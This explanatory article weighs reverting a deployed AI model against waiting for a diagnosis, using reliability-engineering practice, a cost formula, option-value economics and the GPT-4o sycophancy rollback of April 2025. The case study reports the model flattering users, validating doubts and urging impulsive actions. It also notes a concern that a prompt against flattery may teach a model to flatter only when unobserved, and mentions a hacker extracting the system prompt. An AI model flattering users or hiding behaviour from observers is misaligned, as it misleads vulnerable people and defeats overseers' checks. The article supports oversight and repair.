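# Rolling Back a Deployed AI Model Before the Cause of Its Failure Is Known

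## What can be reverted in a deployed model, and why engineers revert first

A company that offers an AI model to the public keeps retraining it, rewriting its instructions or moving it to new hardware. Sometimes harmful outputs start reaching users soon after such a change. The company suspects the change, but nobody can yet explain how it produces the outputs. The company can go back to the earlier version or leave the current one running while engineers look for the cause.

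Diagnosis means finding out which change or condition causes the harmful behaviour. Mitigation is any action that reduces harm now, whether or not anyone knows the cause. A rollback is a mitigation that returns the system, or one part of it, to an earlier version. Ideally that is a known-good version, meaning one that the operator believes (sometimes wrongly) to be free of the fault. A shutdown switches off a model or a feature without restoring an earlier version. The fallback is whatever serves users after the faulty version is gone, which may be an older model, a reduced feature or a human.

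### The layers of a deployed model

What users call "the model" is a stack of parts, and an operator can often revert one without touching the rest.

The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and they take the longest to repair. In Google's podcast episode *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, Ferreira, a technical lead on the safety team for Google's Gemini models, says that even a small extra round of training takes weeks, largely because people have to design the steps and build the data sets. Narrower training, aimed at one behaviour, takes a couple of hours plus a couple more to deploy. Releasing a finished model takes several hours or days. A rollback requires only the release, provided the operator has kept the old weights. When OpenAI reverted an excessively flattering GPT-4o in April 2025, the full rollback took around 24 hours, according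 to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A rollback doesn't undo the answers people have already received from the faulty model. It also leaves the other layers unchanged, and engineers may have tuned some of those to suit the newer weights.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An operator can change it at any time with very little effort. If a bad edit to the prompt caused the trouble, restoring the old text is a complete rollback. If the fault lies in the weights, a new prompt only hides the problem without fixing it. Barnes, a product manager who works with Ferreira, also warns that models do not follow every instruction.

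Serving code is the software and hardware settings that run the model and route requests to it. At Microsoft, according to Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, a gateway receives each request, a load balancer decides where to send it, and an inference engine loads the weights and computes the answer. Faults here can look exactly like faults in the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) mentions faulty graphics processors that returned gibberish. A software rollback can't repair hardware, but engineers could fix another error in the study by moving users in certain regions back to an earlier inference engine. Engineers can quickly send traffic to healthy machines, but a hotfix needs new code, which must pass validation first. Ranganathan and colleagues found that hotfixes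 took longer than any other mitigation.

Filters check the user's prompt or the model's response and block what breaks the operator's rules. Operators can adjust them more or less in real time. The crudest filter blocks the exact wording of a known attack. It is quick to deploy but fails as soon as somebody rephrases the attack. Filters themselves malfunctioned in 3.8% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, either letting harmful content through or blocking harmless requests. Reverting a filter reopens any gaps the newer version closed.

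Operators are most likely to forget user memory, the notes that a system keeps about a person between conversations. Most systems only add to these notes or overwrite them. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead saves a complete snapshot at every write. The paper tested rollback by giving the system a long conversation history, asking it to return to an earlier point as though later events had never happened, and posing questions about that point. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, simply instructing the model to go back scored 2.3% on F1, a measure of how far an answer overlaps with the correct one, while restoring a snapshot scored 36.1%. Two other small models showed the same gap, though larger models may well follow such an instruction better. Given a request in ordinary language, the system picked exactly the right snapshot only 20.5% of the time on that benchmark.

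If an operator restores old weights but leaves user memory unchanged, the old model can still draw on memory saved during the faulty period. That could matter, since OpenAI found that user memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Releasing to a few users first

A rollback has more to undo when more people have received the change, so many operators give a new version to a small group first. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's reliability handbook, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. Operators compare the small group, called the canary, with everyone else, who serve as the control.

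Suppose a new version fails on 20% of requests. If the operator releases it to everybody, 20% of all requests fail. If the operator first sends it only 5% of traffic, as a canary, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. A rise that small barely shows on a chart of total errors, so engineers have to plot the two versions separately. Running both versions at the same time also helps engineers tell whether the release caused the failures, because a comparison of Monday with Tuesday mixes the effect of the release with everything else that changed overnight. The old version is still running, so going back means redirecting only the canary's 5% of traffic.

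Staged release depends on a metric that registers the fault. A web server can log its failed requests, but a model's harmful answer goes out with the same success code as a good one. Users may even prefer the harmful answer, as they did in OpenAI's small-scale test of the flattering GPT-4o. A rare fault may also not appear during the test at all. If it occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a canary release covering 100,000 conversations has about a 37% chance of containing no example, so even perfect detection could miss it. Staged release will catch common, measurable faults early, but many harmful outputs are neither common nor measurable, so operators still end up releasing bad versions to all users.

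### Mitigate first, explain later

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, had a settled view on rollback before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Jennifer Mace (2020) states it plainly in *Generic mitigations*. Users suffer until somebody reduces the damage, so engineers who investigate first prolong the suffering. Investigations are hard to shorten, because a team that could easily find its faults would mostly not have released them. Building actions that work against many different faults is much easier. Mace therefore wants teams to judge themselves by time to mitigate rather than time to fix, and to prepare a few "generic mitigations", which are actions responders can use without fully understanding the outage.

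She lists seven types. She had ordinary online services in mind, so the equivalents for an AI model are analogies, some closer than others.

| Mace's type | In an ordinary service | Closest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Return the program to a known-good state | Serve the earlier weights, or restore the earlier system prompt, filter or inference engine |
| Data rollback | Return only the data | Restore user memory, or the documents the model consults, from a snapshot |
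| Degrade | Do less work but stay up | Switch off one ability, such as image generation, and keep the rest |
| Upsize | Add more copies of the service | Add hardware, which helps with timeouts and rarely with harmful text |
| Block list | Refuse a particular query or user | Filter a known attack prompt or suspend an account |
| Drain | Move traffic to another place | Send requests to another region or a different model |
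| Quarantine | Isolate the user or data that triggers the fault | Confine one customer or type of request to separate machines |

An outage at Google shows how much time reverting first can save. For several hours, customers in Europe could not create new clusters on the company's Kubernetes service, which runs customers' software. By 9:56 a.m. the responders had traced the trouble to a corrupt software image, but they did not yet know where the corruption came from. They began building a tailored fix, had to restart the build, and eventually found another fix; errors reached zero at 12:11 p.m. The review in Google's *Incident Response* concludes that rolling back all images to a known-good state would have ended the incident by 10 a.m. The responders could have done this once they knew the image was at fault, without knowing how it had become corrupt.

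Mace's advice has two conditions. First, the responder must still know what kind of failure it is. If a new release causes the errors and engineers respond by draining traffic to another region, the errors return half an hour later when that region receives the same release. Moving traffic also won't fix a fault in an AI model whose weights are identical in every region. Second, engineers must have practiced the mitigation. Many teams believe they have a safe rollback and discover during an outage that they do not, and even a mitigation that works can have side effects nobody has seen. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, describe a 2016 YouTube outage in which engineers tried a risky way of shedding load and set off a cascading failure. They say the risk of a mitigation should match the severity of the outage. Papapanagiotou,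 Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe AI agents that now carry out some mitigations at Google. Each proposed action first goes through a risk check, because a drain that is safe on a quiet day may be dangerous at peak traffic.

Reverting is a sensible first guess because most production problems follow a change, as Newson (2017) says of Google's systems in *Adventures in SRE-land*. Undoing the latest change therefore has a fair chance of working even when nobody knows the cause.

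The pattern looks weaker for AI services. Chen and colleagues studied serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Rollback resolved 15.2% of them and code fixes 7.6%, but improvised fixes resolved 22.4%, and another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the incidents and customers' own misuse 14.1%, and many of those offer no earlier version to return to. The same symptom often had several possible causes. Most of the incidents involved slow or failed services and only 14.5% involved bad output, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a rollback would stop a model from producing harmful text.

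Engineers took no action or only monitored in 75 of the 156 serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues examined from April to June 2025. That doesn't necessarily justify waiting when a model's weights are faulty, because the fault remains until somebody replaces them, whereas an overloaded server can recover by itself.

Engineers who revert first still need to find the cause, as Google learned with its Home speaker in 2017. A developer noticed that a new software version was fetching voice-recognition files far too often and stopped the release at 25% of users. The team blamed a different bug, raised the limit on requests and resumed. Errors appeared, the team raised the limit again, and the release reached every device on a Saturday. Users lost half their requests that weekend. Each mitigation had worked, but Google concluded that the team should have held the release after the first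 one until it knew the root cause.

### Three questions about what can be undone

Engineers who revert first assume that a rollback is easy to reverse and that they can continue the investigation afterwards. Neither is guaranteed for an AI model, and a harmful answer can do a kind of damage that an outage rarely does. It helps to ask separately whether the operator can undo the action, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether engineers can recover the evidence, because the answers can differ within one incident.

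An operator who has rolled back weights needlessly can redeploy the newer ones, though this takes another release. A rollback becomes permanent when it destroys the newer state. In the memory system that Su and colleagues built, restoring a snapshot discards the later ones, including anything true and useful that the user had added since. Copying the later snapshots beforehand makes the rollback reversible.

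A rollback does not undo harm already done. A wrong answer that nobody acted on needs at most a correction. But if the model sent messages or deleted files, or if a person in distress followed its advice, going back to last week's version changes none of that. Su and colleagues say their system does not try to reverse side effects in outside services. Each further hour of exposure is worse when the harm is irreversible, and this counts heavily in deciding whether to revert or wait.

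An operator who rolls back quickly risks losing evidence, because engineers can no longer watch the faulty version fail once it stops serving users. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* puts stopping the damage first but adds that responders can still preserve evidence such as logs. For an AI model, that means keeping the weights, the system prompt, the filter settings, the exact build of the serving code and a record of the full text that the model received. Production systems assemble that text from many sources, and Barnes points out that people often do not realise how complicated it has become. With this evidence saved, engineers can replay the bad conversations on a private copy while users have the older version.

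A replay on a quiet test machine may not reproduce a fault that appears only under heavy load or on one damaged processor. In that case, the operator can leave a small share of live traffic on the suspect version and watch it closely, but some users will then keep receiving harmful outputs so that engineers can find the cause.

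## When reverting first costs less than waiting for the cause

Mace argues for mitigating first because users suffer while engineers look for the cause, but a rollback has drawbacks too. Users lose whatever the newer version did better, engineers can no longer observe the fault live, and the harm may continue anyway. A short formula can weigh these drawbacks against the harm of waiting. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not any operator's actual procedure.

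### A simple cost comparison

The formula needs six quantities. Harm and lost value must be in the same unit, either money or anything else the operator can add up.

- *h* is the excess harm rate: the harm per hour that the current version causes beyond what the fallback would cause.
- *T* is the number of hours engineers still need to find the cause and fix it.
- *s* is the number of hours a rollback takes.
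- *p* is the chance that the rollback removes the harm.
- *c* is the value users lose in each hour they spend on the older version.
- *K* is the fixed cost of switching, including lost evidence, some of which the law may oblige the operator to keep.

An operator who waits for the cause lets the harm run for T hours, at a cost of h·T.

An operator who reverts first still bears the harm for the s hours that the rollback takes. Over the remaining T − s hours, the harm continues only if the rollback fails, which has probability 1 − p. Users lose c in each of those hours, and the switch costs K. The total is:

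h·s + (1 − p)·h·(T − s) + c·(T − s) + K

Subtracting this from h·T leaves (p·h − c)(T − s) − K. So the operator should revert first if:

(p·h − c)(T − s) > K

The first bracket is the average saving in each hour after the rollback takes effect, and the second is the number of such hours.

Suppose the faulty version causes 100 units of excess harm an hour, and users lose 10 units of value an hour on the older version. A rollback takes 24 hours, about as long as OpenAI needed for GPT-4o, and switching adds a one-time loss of 500. Engineers expect to take 120 hours to diagnose and fix the fault, so the older version would run for 96 hours. If the rollback has a 0.7 chance of working, it prevents an expected loss of (70 − 10) × 96 = 5,760, far more than the 500 lost by switching, so the operator should revert. The total expected loss is 12,000 if the operator waits and 6,740 if it reverts. Reverting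 breaks even when its chance of working is about 0.15, so it is worthwhile even if the operator thinks it will probably fail.

Harm done during the rollback accounts for 2,400 of the 6,740. A quick change to a filter or the system prompt could reduce that harm while the release is under way.

If p·h is smaller than c, reverting loses value every hour, however long the investigation lasts. In this example, that happens when p is below 0.10. T covers only the hours still to come, so having already investigated for two days is no reason to delay reverting.

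Engineers rarely know T in advance, and relying on its most likely value can lead them to the wrong choice. Suppose four incidents in five take 26 hours to solve and the fifth takes 496. The average is still 120 hours. Reverting first loses 380 in each quick incident, because the fix arrives only two hours after the rollback finishes, but saves 27,820 in the slow one. The average saving is again 5,260, although an operator who follows the rule will do worse than by waiting in four incidents out of five.

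There is some evidence that T is longer for AI. Chen and colleagues found that incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services took an average of 1.12 time units to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for its other cloud services (the company withheld the real hours). They attribute this partly to the difficulty of finding root causes. Their study gives no value for p because it counts the incidents that a rollback resolved but not the rollbacks that failed.

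Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a related calculation on classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. They assigned a penalty of 1 to each wrong prediction, a variable penalty to retraining, and a fifth of the retraining penalty to a rollback. Their policy sent every retrained model through a canary stage and rolled it back if it did worse than its predecessor or if the incoming data looked corrupt. They wrongly predicted that this policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones. When the penalty for retraining was no higher than that for a single error, removing the canary stage, and with it the rollback, improved the result on 11 of 13 data streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full policy beat three simpler ones at once on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties.

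That is roughly what the formula predicts, since a rollback saves little when a new repair takes almost no resources. But every error in these tests was equally serious and none was permanent, so the results are a weak guide to cases where a model produces harmful text. The study does identify a complication for p. A model can get worse because the world has changed since its training, and then the previous version is out of date too. Corrupt data can cause the same rise in errors, but in that case rolling back is the right response.

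### When the rollback itself does damage

So far a failed rollback leaves things as they were. It can also make them worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Let q be the chance of that and w the extra harm per hour if it happens. The condition becomes:

(p·h − q·w − c)(T − s) > K

With q at 0.05 and w at 200, the left side falls from 5,760 to 4,800, and the operator should still revert. If the rollback could cause ten times the present harm (w = 1,000), a 5.5% chance of that harm is enough to make waiting the better choice.

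The 5.5% figure applies if nobody intervenes for 96 hours. If engineers notice the new damage within two hours and need 24 more to undo the rollback, the extra harm lasts 26 hours instead of 96, and its expected amount falls by almost three quarters. So it is worth watching the older version closely after restoring it.

Operators can also reduce q in advance by practising the rollback, as Mace advises, and by saving everything the old version needs. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), that may include the previous configuration, the versions of the tools the model calls, the routing settings and a record of whether the old version can read memory in the new format. If it cannot, the old version could fail in ways it did not before.

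### Repairable and permanent harm

The value of h depends heavily on how much of the harm people can repair afterwards. Harm should count in full if it is permanent, and otherwise at the cost of repairing it.

Suppose a coding agent corrupts 20 customer databases an hour. If every database has a backup and each restoration costs 5, the harm is 100 an hour, as in the example above. If one of the 20 has no backup and is worth 1,000, the harm rises to 19 × 5 + 1,000 = 1,095 an hour. The break-even value of p then falls from about 15% to 1.4%, so even a rollback with very little chance of success becomes worth trying.

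An estimate of the harm from waiting should also count in full any harm that people could repair but will never discover. If a model gives someone a wrong dose and nobody finds out, nobody will correct it, however easy the correction would have been.

The line between reversible and irreversible harm isn't sharp. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if whatever people can do is not enough. That fits AI incidents fairly well. A refund and an apology may largely make up for a wrong bill but do almost nothing to remedy a leaked medical history.

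A small chance of catastrophe can outweigh all the other expected harm. Suppose each hour on the faulty version carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that the operator values at 100 million. This adds 1,000 an hour to the expected harm, ten times the ordinary harm in the example. Waiting is then the wrong decision, even though the chance of the disaster over the 96 hours at stake is only about 1 in 1,000.

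Both numbers are guesses, so someone who chooses them freely can justify any action. Counting only *excess* harm in h partly guards against this. If the older version carries the same chance of disaster, the catastrophic term cancels out. If the older version lacks a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, the term counts against reverting. To count a possible disaster in favor of reverting, the operator therefore needs a reason to believe that this particular fault makes one more likely, not just that AI models in general might cause one.

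Severe harm can also make a shutdown better than a rollback. Suppose a shutdown takes one hour, is certain to stop the harm and costs users 200 an hour, with the same fixed cost of 500. At an ordinary harm of 100 an hour, the shutdown costs more than it saves. The catastrophic term raises h to 1,100, and a shutdown then saves 106,600 compared with waiting, while a rollback with a 0.7 chance of working saves 72,460. The shutdown saves more because it is faster and more certain, which matters more as the harm grows.

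### Option value

The formula treats the choice as final, but an operator can usually choose again once engineers know more. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, worked out how this changes irreversible decisions with uncertain future benefits, such as clearing land. An owner who leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but cannot get it back once it is cleared. If the owner expects to learn more about the forest's worth, leaving it alone has extra value because the owner can act on that information. This is its option value, which environmental economists call quasi-option value. Henry's result, that somebody who expects to learn more before choosing again should take a less irreversible position today, is called the "irreversibility effect". Rauchs and Willinger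 (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for it in the choices of experimental subjects.

Doing nothing about a faulty model is often the irreversible choice, whereas in the forest example the irreversible choice is to act. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, analysed a case with this structure. If a lake may be close to losing its trout for good, an authority can control pollution now and allow it again if it learns that the lake was safe, but controlling pollution after the trout are gone won't bring them back.

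In a two-period example, again with invented numbers, a law firm's new AI assistant is worth 10 more than the old one in each period. The new version has a 20% chance of being faulty. A faulty version that stays in use for even one period will expose a confidential archive, causing a one-time loss of 70 that nothing can reduce. The firm gains 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 70 = 6 on average if it keeps the new version and 0 if it goes back to the old one for good, so on that comparison it should keep the new version.

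Now suppose engineers will know by the second period whether the new version is faulty. A firm that reverts today gives up the first 10, but it can reinstate the new version if the engineers clear it. That is 80% likely, so reverting gains 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, which is better than the 6 from keeping the new version. The engineers' answer can't help a firm that kept the new version running, because by then the archive is either safe or already public.

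Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of postponing a decision when one expects to learn, minus its value when one does not. A firm that reverted and learned nothing would face the same odds in the second period. Reinstating the new version would then yield 10 − 14 = −4, so the firm would keep the old version and gain 0. Postponing is worth 8 when the firm expects to learn, so the quasi-option value is 8 − 0 = 8.

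Keeping the new version can be the right choice even when the option value is positive. If the exposure cost 55 instead of 70, keeping it would be worth 20 − 11 = 9, and the firm should run it despite the risk of permanent harm. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote their view that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against its costs in the usual way.

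OECD's *Quasi-option value* bases the argument on three conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If any of them is missing, reverting first is no longer the better choice in the example. If no information is coming, reverting is worth 0 and the firm should keep the new version. If the firm could undo the exposure at no cost, running the new version first would be worth 18, made up of 10 now and an average of 8 later. If the rollback destroyed the new version, the firm could never reinstate it, so reverting would again be worth 0. The argument therefore requires the rollback to be easier to reverse than the exposure.

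In a real incident, both reverting and waiting may cause permanent losses. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where societies cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions and cannot reverse the warming if they hold back. When an operator reverts a model, the permanent loss is the evidence that disappears with the live fault. Saving the weights, settings and conversations first prevents most of that loss, and the option-value argument then clearly favours reverting.

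All this assumes that engineers will learn the cause whether or not the faulty version stays in public use. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Sometimes only the irreversible action produces the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether a field holds oil. That somewhat strengthens the case for taking the action. They add that the amount of drilling needed matters, since a few exploratory wells may reveal nearly everything. The equivalent for a model is to leave a small share of traffic on the suspect version.

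Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applied the same distinction to society's adoption of AI. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period and has a 40% chance of also causing damage of 30 in each. One period of full use loses 2 on average, but it also shows whether the damage is real. If society can then stop, the second period is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, for a total of 4. If society cannot stop, the two periods together lose 4 on average. Gans concluded that when people can learn about harms only through real use, they should generally adopt faster, especially if they can reverse course. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommended gradual adoption, but by Gans's account they assumed that people learn about harms over time regardless of how much they use the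 technology.

During an incident, a replay on a private copy shows which assumption holds. If the fault appears only under live traffic, Gans's argument somewhat supports a small live test, as long as the harm is repairable.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the theory's original results covered only all-or-nothing choices or benefits that rise linearly. Later economists found exceptions when the choice is a matter of degree, which would include choosing what percentage of traffic to move. Narain and her co-authors think the genuine exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the effect holds if information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility, which seems true of an operator who has saved both versions.

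Option value may also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD chapter describes, it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. An operator with an hour to spare would probably gain more from estimating h and p than from estimating option value.

### A rollback is also a test

Reverting a change provides evidence about whether it caused the failure. Suppose engineers think there is a 70% chance that the latest change is the cause. If it is, there is a 10% chance that the harm continues after a rollback, perhaps because user memory still holds material from the faulty period. If the change is not the cause, there is a 95% chance that the harm continues and a 5% chance that it stops by coincidence.

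Suppose the operator reverts the change and the harm persists. The probability that the change caused the harm and the harm still persists is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that something else caused the harm and it persists is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the change was the cause falls from 0.7 to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.285), or about 0.20, so engineers can look for other causes. If the harm stops instead, the same calculation raises the probability to about 0.98.

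If the harm stops after a rollback, that is weaker evidence against the change than it looks, because some faults go away on their own. About a fifth of the incidents that Chen and colleagues classified did. If there were a 0.2 chance of the harm stopping even though the change hadn't caused it, seeing it stop would raise the probability that the change was the cause only to about 0.91. Engineers can check by reapplying the change to a private copy and seeing whether the fault returns.

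These figures also refine the cost formula. The rollback removes the harm only if the change caused the failure and the rollback works, so p is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, a little below the 0.7 in the first example. The left side becomes 5,088, and the decision stays the same. The value of the information from the rollback should be subtracted from K, since engineers may save hours by learning that they suspected the wrong cause.

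Operators often change several things at once and want to revert them all. Suppose a release contained new weights, a new system prompt and a new filter. The probability of having caused the failure is 0.4 for the weights, 0.2 for the prompt and 0.1 for the filter, with a 0.3 chance that the cause lies elsewhere. The error rates are as before. The table compares reverting everything with reverting only the weights.

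| | Revert all three | Revert only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the harm stops | 0.645 | 0.39 |
| If it stops, chance that the weights were the cause | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| If it persists, chance that the weights were the cause | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Reverting the weights, prompt and filter together is much more likely to stop the harm than reverting only one. But if the harm does stop, engineers learn only that the cause was probably somewhere in the release. The weights are still twice as likely to be the cause as the prompt and four times as likely as the filter. If the harm persists, engineers learn more, because all three become less likely causes at once.

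While people are being harmed, it makes sense to revert everything at once, even though this is a weaker test of the cause. Engineers can look for the cause afterwards by ablation, which means removing one component at a time to see which one causes the failure. They can do this on a private copy at no risk to users. Ablation can mislead if the failure needs two changes together, such as a new prompt that does harm only with the new weights. Removing either change then stops the harm, so engineers who try only one may blame it alone.

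### When nobody knows the numbers

Nobody knows h, p or T precisely during an incident, so the formula's result looks more exact than it is. The operator can still decide without exact values by working out how far off each estimate would have to be to change the decision. The table shows this for the first example, changing one quantity at a time.

| Quantity | Estimate | Value at which waiting becomes cheaper | Size of the error |
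|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rollback works (p) | 0.7 | below 0.15 | 4.6 times too high |
| Excess harm per hour (h) | 100 | below 22 | 4.6 times too high |
| Value lost per hour on the old version (c) | 10 | above 65 | 6.5 times too low |
| Hours to diagnose and fix (T) | 120 | below 32 | 3.7 times too high |
| Hours to roll back (s) | 24 | above 112 | 4.7 times too low |
| Fixed cost of switching (K) | 500 | above 5,760 | 11.5 times too low |

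The decision is most sensitive to errors in T. If an engineer says the cause will be clear by tomorrow morning, it is worth asking why they expect that. A more precise figure for K would hardly change the decision.

The estimate of h should account for false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of the generative AI incidents that automatic monitors reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. If there is an 11% chance that no excess harm exists, the expected value of h falls from 100 to 89, and the left side is still about 5,000. A false alarm rate this high justifies spending a few minutes reading the reported outputs, but not waiting for days.

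The table does not show what happens when several estimates are wrong at once. If h, p and the hours saved are each 1.5 times too high, and c and K are each 1.5 times too low, the left side is about 1,030 against a K of 750, so reverting is still better, but not by much. If every error is a factor of two, p·h is 17.5 and c is 20, so reverting loses value every hour. Errors of that size are plausible on the first day of an incident, but they are less likely to all favor reverting unless they share one mistaken belief as their cause. For example, an operator convinced that the latest release is to blame may overestimate both p and h by attributing to the release harm that the older version was also causing. The operator can test that belief directly by running the reported prompts through both versions, which often takes less time than a rollback if the old weights have been kept.

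## GPT-4o in April 2025: reverted in days, explained afterwards

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter people. The company restored the previous version within days, before it could explain what had gone wrong. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 30 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and a longer one on 2 May.

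| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early usage and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was not acceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Wednesday 30 April | Announced the rollback and blamed short-term feedback |
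| Friday 2 May | Published an early account of the cause |

The first people to receive the update had it for about five days, and the rollback took only the last day. More than half of that time passed before OpenAI changed anything, because it was still deciding over the weekend whether the new version was bad. Detecting the problem earlier would have helped users more than rolling back faster. OpenAI had also made the problem harder to detect. It expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it, and it later admitted that its release notes included too little information about the changes. Users who noticed odd praise from ChatGPT that Friday couldn't easily connect it with a new version.

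### Sycophancy and its harms

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes sycophancy as a model putting agreement with the user ahead of accurate information. When she asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, it called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her "great instincts". She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

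OpenAI listed worse behaviour than this kind of praise. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company linked this to mental health risks, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that sycophancy can also confirm false beliefs about health or money.

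An overly agreeable model mostly harms users who are mistaken or unwell, and they may not complain, because its answers please them. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the update had hurt, and it would have struggled to produce one. But even a rare harm adds up across 500 million weekly users. If one in a million made a seriously bad decision because of the update (an invented rate), that would be 500 people in a week.

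### Why the prompt came first and the rollback took a day

OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night because it could do that fastest. By OpenAI's account, this was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly while it prepared the rollback, but the tendency to flatter remained in the weights.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt during the update and again after the rollback. According to Goldman, the first text instructed the model to try to "match the user's vibe", and the second instructed it to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If both texts are genuine, the original prompt encouraged some of the behaviour people complained about. The second text may differ from what OpenAI wrote on Sunday night, since Pliny obtained it later.

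The comparison also suggests that OpenAI did not restore the service exactly as it was before 24 April. Users probably received the old weights with a new prompt that discouraged flattery, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman why the prompt change might not be a lasting fix. Telling a model not to be sycophantic may only teach it to avoid sycophancy when somebody would notice, so the flattery continues in a form that is harder to measure. That risk was acceptable for a day or so while OpenAI was restoring the old weights. If OpenAI had stopped after the prompt change, it might have seen fewer complaints and concluded too early that the problem was over.

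The rollback itself was slower because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Engineers had to replace the model while ChatGPT kept answering hundreds of millions of people. Presumably they moved traffic in stages and checked each one. A rushed switch could have caused an outage, and speed mattered less because the Sunday prompt change had already reduced the harm from each hour of delay.

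### The cause, as OpenAI understood it on 2 May

In the 30 April post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Two days later, it published a more complicated explanation, which it still called an early assessment.

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and one or more reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and OpenAI gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together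 they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can combine into a harmful one. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5. User ratings score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total score is a weighted average of the two signals.

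| Weight on the primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Score of the candid answer | Score of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training starts at the top row. Suppose two separate changes each reduce the primary signal's weight by 0.1. Either change alone moves training to the middle row, where the candid answer still scores higher, but together they move it to the bottom row, where training begins to reward flattery. An engineer who tested each change separately would have approved both. The real update was surely more complicated, since a change to the training data can weaken a signal's influence without altering its formal weight.

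OpenAI did not need any of this to start rolling back the model on Monday 28 April. It knew that the new version behaved worse than the old one and that it still had the old one. If it had waited even for the early assessment, users would have had the flattering model until at least 2 May. They would have had it longer, because OpenAI would still have had to fix the model, and it was still testing fixes on 30 April.

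A full diagnosis would not have given OpenAI a better option that Monday either. Training had merged all the changes into one set of weights, so engineers could not remove the thumbs-up signal and keep the rest without retraining the model. The rollback discarded the whole update, so users lost for a while any improvements in how the model handled memory and recent information. That loss looks small beside the harms OpenAI named, so the cost rule favours reverting even if the estimates are rough.

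### The launch decision

OpenAI had a chance to avoid the failure before 24 April, since it says new versions had to go through several kinds of review. Automated evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, an A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version.

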